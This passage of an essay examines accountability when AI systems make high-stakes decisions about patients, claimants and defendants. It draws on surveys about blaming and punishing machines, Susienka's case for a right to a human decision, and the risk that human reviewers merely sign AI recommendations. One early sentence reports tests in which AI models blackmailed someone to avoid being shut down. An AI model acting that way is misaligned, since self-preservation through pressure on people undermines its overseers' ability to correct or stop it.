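The military study doesn't show that an agent with nothing at stake would be just as careful. The doctors whose patients couldn't sue had trained for years under people who criticised them, and they still had colleagues, commanding officers and consciences. Frakes and Gruber studied the absence of one threat among people whom many other threats had already shaped. An AI system that had never had anything to lose would be a different case.

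Psychological findings about people don't transfer easily to AI systems either. People defend decisions they have made partly because being wrong is unpleasant. A model might do the same because it learned from text people wrote, or it might not. Tests in which models blackmailed someone to avoid being shut down suggest that a threat can make a model behave worse too. That evidence comes from testing models directly, and only more tests of that kind could show whether an AI system with something to lose would read a scan more carefully.

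## What is owed to the person the decision is about?

Improving an AI that reads scans would help future patients, but not the man whose cancer the hospital has already missed. He may want an apology, an explanation or someone to be fired. Psychologists have begun asking the public what they want when a machine harms someone, and the answers don't fit any theory of accountability very neatly.

### Whom people blame

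Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, turned Sparrow's example of the aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers into an experiment. Some participants read that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and others that it was EMEX2, an AI system that could make its own decisions. They then rated the moral responsibility of the pilot and of the general who had sent the aircraft, each from 1 to 7. The researchers recruited 398 people online and kept 307 (103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany), mostly dropping people who hadn't paid attention or had answered too fast.

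Sparrow had expected people to baulk at the idea of a morally responsible machine, but these participants didn't. EMEX2's average rating was above the middle of the scale in the United States and Germany, and not clearly different from the middle in Japan. People did hold Woods more responsible than EMEX2, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. They also held the general more responsible when he had sent the machine, though still less so than a human pilot. The average for the general and the pilot together hardly changed, so some of the blame that Woods would have taken seems to move up to the person who gave the order. (Kneer and Christen write at one point that people partly excuse a commander who works with a machine, but their own ratings show the opposite.)

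This fits Danaher's prediction that people will look for a culprit even when nobody deserves punishment. But the study's questions were about responsibility, and someone can call a machine responsible without wanting anything done to it.

Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020) asked about punishment directly in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*. They gave 3,315 Americans a short story in which an AI program, a robot or a human, either supervised or alone, caused harm in medicine or war. Participants rated the culprit from 0 to 3.

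| Average rating (0 to 3) | AI program or robot | Human being |
|---|---|---|
| How responsible is it? | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| How much should it be punished? | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| How aware was it of what it did? | 0.54 | 1.92 |

Participants were split on punishing machines, which the average alone doesn't show. The standard deviation was 1.28, compared with about 1.12 if equal numbers had chosen 0, 1, 2 and 3, so many participants must have picked 0 or 3. Lima and colleagues confirm that a significant number wanted no punishment at all.

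The people who read about machines also rated, on a scale from −2 to 2, what punishment would achieve. They doubted that it would provide retribution (−0.89) or deter the machine from doing the same again (−0.75). They also opposed letting machines own property (−0.96), although a machine without property can't pay a fine. A smaller survey of 244 people, chosen to resemble the American population, gave similar results.

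Participants did think, on balance, that a machine could learn from its punishment (0.55). But those who thought so were no keener to punish it than those who didn't, whereas those who expected deterrence or retribution were. This is evidence against the idea that people say "punish" and mean "retrain". Lima and colleagues suggest that people may want to teach other people that the act was wrong, which is close to what Altehenger and Menges say about protest.

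Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, describe an older experiment in which a computer program gave people an unfair share of some money. The participants were willing to give up part of their own reward so that the program would get less too, and only later recognised that money meant nothing to it. Ungless and colleagues call research on the wish to punish AI "scant", and they worry about a "satisfaction gap" between what courts do and what victims want. Punishing the developer may not satisfy someone who is angry with the machine. Deleting the machine may not either, since people don't generally think that switching a machine off harms it.

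### Weaker outrage at algorithms

People may be less angry about discrimination by an algorithm than by a person. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, told participants about a technology firm that hired almost no women because its screener rated female applicants lower. The screener was a person in one version and a self-learning algorithm in the other. On a scale from 0 to 100, outrage averaged 73 at the person and 61 at the algorithm. Participants thought the algorithm was less prejudiced, which statistically accounted for the whole difference in outrage.

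The effect is modest. The first 240 participants showed no statistically significant difference, so the researchers publicly registered a plan to add more and went on to about 800. In a British sample of 1,503 people, chosen to resemble the population, the difference was 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.42 in the American sample. The effect also depends on what people know about the algorithm's makers. When participants read that the algorithm came from a male-run company that underpaid women, they were about as outraged at it as at a human.

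In another of these studies, men rated how liable the firm was for intentional discrimination. They gave it 67 out of 100 when a human had done the screening and 49 when an algorithm had. This difference could help companies escape blame, but the participants had just read that the law requires discriminatory intent, so the lower rating may simply have been a sensible reading of the law.

Later studies have mostly tested related questions rather than repeating these experiments, and their results don't all agree. Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022), in *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, report four studies with 1,252 people that support the claim in the title. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti (2026), in *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, found that women, older adults and members of racial minorities responded badly to a company whose algorithm disadvantaged their own group, particularly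 if it had learned from unrepresentative data or used something like a postcode as a stand-in for race. Their hypotheses compare algorithms with other algorithms, so the results don't contradict those of Bigman and colleagues. But they are a reminder that bystanders' reactions may be a poor guide to how the people affected feel.

### What a survey can't settle

None of this settles what anyone owes the patient. Kneer and Christen still think blaming machines makes no sense, even though they found that people do it. A woman who loses a job to a biased algorithm has lost as much as one who loses it to a biased manager, and her claim is no weaker because strangers are 12 points less outraged. The surveys are better evidence of how people will react. For example, a hospital probably can't expect the patient to be satisfied if all it offers him is the news that it has switched off the scan reader.

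The surveys also leave out decisions that are correct but still terrible for the person they concern, because every survey story is about a crime, a mistake or an injustice.

### When the decision is correct

Suppose a woman needs a liver transplant, and there aren't enough livers for everyone on the waiting list. An AI system ranks her too low to get one, and every transplant doctor who looks at the case agrees with the ranking. She learns the result from an app. There is no error for anyone to answer for.

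The hospital has still wronged her, on the view that the philosopher Christine Susienka defends in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026). When a doctor denies someone life-saving treatment, or a judge sends someone to prison for life, a human being has to "bear the moral weight" of the decision. To do that, the doctor must not only tell the patient but first endorse the judgment as her own, for this particular patient, knowing what it will do to the patient's life.

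Susienka bases this on an idea from Stephen Darwall, who distinguished two kinds of respect in 1977. Appraisal respect is esteem that people earn, as when a surgeon admires a colleague's technique. Recognition respect means giving some fact about a person its proper weight when deciding how to treat them. Here, that fact is that they are a person, a moral agent like anyone else, so everyone is entitled to this respect without earning it. A judge may think a burglar is a thoroughly bad man and still owe him recognition respect when she sentences him.

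For Susienka, only someone who can see the burglar as an equal can give him this. An AI system could treat all defendants the same by applying one rule to them, but nobody would have recognised any of them. She thinks recognition also depends on shared vulnerability. The doctor has a body that will fail, and the judge could in principle end up in prison. An AI system has no such body and, Susienka believes, no emotions or self-consciousness, so it can't feel compassion.

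Susienka is concerned with how the doctor regards the patient before any response, whereas Vallor and Vierkant's vulnerability gap concerns whether the patient's response can reach the people behind the decision. The doctor also doesn't need to have anything to lose. A surgeon whose job is safe can bear the weight of a refusal, while one terrified of a lawsuit may be thinking mainly about himself.

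Susienka separates this complaint from accountability for error. In the usual responsibility gap, something has gone wrong and it is unclear who should answer for it. In her cases, the decision may be right, and it was clearly the job of the patient's doctor or the defendant's judge, who has stepped aside. There is nothing to compensate or correct, so the hospital could do everything the sufficiency view requires and the woman would still have this complaint.

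One of Susienka's supporting arguments is weaker. She objects that AI systems judge people by statistics, and says she deserves "a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me". But good doctors also look at how similar patients have done. She even writes that probability gives no information about an individual case, which can't be right. If nine in ten people with a condition survive an operation, that is a very good reason for someone with that condition to have it.

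Susienka's conclusion also needs much more argument than Darwall's idea provides. The doctors and patients who wrote the rules for sharing out livers may have spent months thinking about what they owed to each person on the list, and more carefully than a tired surgeon could at two in the morning. Susienka could reply that they never considered this woman. Much of the disagreement is about whether following a good general rule can be a way of respecting each person it applies to, which people disputed long before AI.

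Susienka also argues from the effect on the people who hand their decisions over. Judges who sentence real people must keep asking whether the punishments are decent, and citizens who help run their society continue to feel responsible for it. She fears that both would lose these habits. This is partly a prediction, and she offers little evidence for it.

### A right to a human decision

Susienka concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and she wants public debate to determine which. Versions of this right already exist in law. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people refuse a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *From digital rights to international human rights* describes exceptions for contracts, national laws and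 consent, though in some of those cases the person can still ask for a human to intervene. China's 2021 data protection law and several American state laws contain similar rights. *The right to human decision* reports that the African Union, Canada, the United Arab Emirates and Uruguay have also endorsed the idea in some form.

Many of these provisions offer human review of a decision that a machine has already made. That is less than Susienka asks for, especially if no human looks at the case until the person complains.

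In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) observed that no jurisdiction had precisely defined a right to a human decision. Susienka lists him among the right's advocates, but that seems to be a mistake. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he examines the possible justifications for the right and finds each inadequate. He suggests that people should insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. On his view, the woman who needs a liver could demand an accurate and fair ranking, but if she got one, she would have no further complaint about who or what produced it.

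John Tasioulas, a legal philosopher at Oxford, is more sympathetic to the right. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023), he argues that the debate about AI judges has focused too much on outputs, such as whether rulings conform to the law, and neglected the process. He thinks the process should be judged on explainability, answerability and reciprocity, among other things. In a courtroom, these would presumably mean that the defendant can learn the reasons for his sentence, and that somebody who lives under the same laws has to stand by them. Tasioulas doesn't think this shows that AI could never properly replace a judge. He and Susienka agree that a person can lose something even when the output is perfect. Huq's critics would have to show that this loss is large enough to justify a legal right.

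### The patients a human would have lost

Huq's position is most persuasive when the machine makes better decisions than people do. Suppose hospitals consider 10,000 people a year for a life-saving treatment. Doctors wrongly refuse 300 people whom it would have saved, and an AI system wrongly refuses 200. Keeping the doctors means 100 more deaths a year. Everyone the doctors refuse is refused by a person who has to live with the decision, but 100 of them could have had the treatment. Someone who didn't know whether she would be among those 100 would have little reason to choose the doctors.

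Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, but she asks people to be honest about what they give up by using it. She doesn't say how much that loss should count against lives. She also accepts that someone whom the courts have repeatedly treated unfairly might prefer an AI judge, and she wouldn't stop them. Something similar may happen in medicine, where Bigman, Yam and colleagues found that the threat of inequality made people more willing to let an algorithm decide (*Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making*).

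That concession is hard to reconcile with her argument about the people who hand decisions over. A defendant can give up what a judge owes him, but not the public's interest in having judges who still think about whether their sentences are decent.

It is also much less clear what would make a machine better at sentencing. Doctors can at least estimate how long someone would live with a new liver, but nobody can check whether five years was the right sentence for a burglary. Susienka discusses COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. It wrongly rated Black people as high risk more often than white people, and wrongly rated white people as low risk more often than Black people. The program's owner rejects many of the criticisms, and whether the ratings were unfair depends largely on how one defines fairness. Even if COMPAS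 predicted new crimes perfectly, someone would still have to decide how many years a risk of reoffending should add to a sentence.

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) criticise the idea that machines must be an improvement because people decide so badly. They argue that this idea overlooks the special emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about human beings.

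### Officials who bear no weight

Humans don't always take these considerations into account either. Having a human decide did little good for the people whose claims Cigna doctors reportedly rejected in batches, or for the victims of officials in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

Susienka could answer that these officials failed in a duty. People often break promises, and nobody concludes that promises don't matter. The patient can also reproach a doctor who could have looked at the file and didn't, but not a program that could never have cared about the patient.

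But this reply weakens the right in practice. The patient has a claim to someone who takes her seriously. Because no court can tell whether a doctor felt the seriousness of a refusal or was thinking about something else, the law can only guarantee her someone with the right job title.

A court can require the doctor to read the whole file, listen to the patient, write reasons that address this patient's circumstances, and sign them. A serious person would do all of this anyway, but a callous doctor could do it too, and it would still be worth having. It takes time, though, and employers often buy the software to save time.

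Some officials may have become numb after feeling too much. A doctor who refuses 20 people a week can't grieve for each of them and keep working. Susienka says such a decision "ought not leave us cold", which is fair if it means the doctor should take every case seriously. Expecting her to suffer over every one would be cruel, and probably bad for later patients.

### Five minutes a ruling

One compromise is to have an AI system recommend a decision and a human make it. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes Nevada's plan to do something like this for appeals over unemployment benefits. An AI system would use the hearing transcript and the evidence to recommend approving, denying or modifying a claim. A human referee would review the recommendation and sign it if they agreed. The aim was to cut the time for each ruling from three hours to five minutes.

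A referee can finish two or three rulings in an eight-hour day if each takes three hours, and 96 if each takes five minutes. If he disagreed with the system, he would have to revise the ruling, and the department would investigate the discrepancy. An investigation might well expose faults in the software, but disagreeing would also make work for the referee and draw attention to him, when he could agree just by signing. A claimant could get a ruling signed by a referee who never read her evidence.

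People may follow a machine even without that pressure. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people assess candidates for 16 occupations with the help of simulated AI models, some of which favoured candidates of particular races. The participants tended to mirror the models' preferences, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). European law does little about this. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* notes that there is no guidance on how to judge the quality of a human review. Susienka expects people who can overrule a system to do so rarely, and warns that they may become crumple zones, taking the blame for the system's failures.

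A doctor can rely on a machine and still make the decision herself, just as a surgeon does when she trusts blood tests that she couldn't carry out. That probably depends on whether she still has a question to answer when the machine has finished. If the system estimates that a patient has a 15 per cent chance of surviving a year with a new liver, the doctor has to decide whether that is too low to justify using one, but if its output is "refuse", she only has to decide whether to object.

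An employer could test how much its referees really decide by mixing some deliberately wrong recommendations with the real ones and counting how many the referees catch. It could correct the rest before they reach anyone. If the referees catch almost none, the claimants aren't getting a human decision in any meaningful sense.

Someone who only delivers a machine's decision can still do some good. Most people would probably rather hear from a nurse than from an app that they won't get a liver transplant. But the nurse should be honest that a machine made the decision, and if the patient asks why she thinks it is right, she may not be able to answer.

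### Where the claim is strongest

Susienka sets aside weapons and self-driving cars, where there is often no time for a human to take over and no existing relationship like the one between doctor and patient. Among the cases she discusses, her argument seems strongest for criminal sentencing. A sentence condemns an offender as well as confining him, and a program with no view of what he did can't really condemn him. Courts also usually have time, and the argument from accuracy is weakest there. The main drawback of leaving sentencing to judges is inconsistency. Two judges may punish the same crime very differently, and a defendant who gets the harsher one may spend extra years in prison. A program could reduce this by showing judges the sentences others gave in similar cases, without recommending one.

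The claim is also strong when a doctor refuses life-saving treatment, but honoring it there may mean that more patients die. Suppose doctors who see the machine's estimates and then decide for themselves lose ten more patients a year than the machine would alone. That is far better than losing 100 more, but probably few people on the waiting list would accept ten more deaths a year so that a human could decide.

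For unemployment benefits, full human decisions would mainly mean more spending and longer waits. Deciding 10,000 appeals takes 30,000 hours at three hours each, compared with about 830 hours at five minutes each. The difference is the work of roughly 18 full-time referees, and if the state doesn't hire them, people without wages have to wait longer. If half of the appeals fail, the state could save about half of the referees' time by letting the system approve claims and requiring a full human decision only for refusals. The referee would then know that the system had recommended refusal, which might influence the decision. Employers who contest claims might also object to losing without a full human decision, though they usually have less at stake than someone who can't pay the rent.

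The argument is weakest for reading a scan. Whether there is a tumour is a question of fact, and letting software look for one shows the patient no less respect. The argument is stronger for deciding what to do about the tumour and for telling the patient about it. The patient whose cancer the hospital missed had no complaint of Susienka's kind when the AI system read his scan, but he would have one if an automated message told him that it was now too late to treat him.
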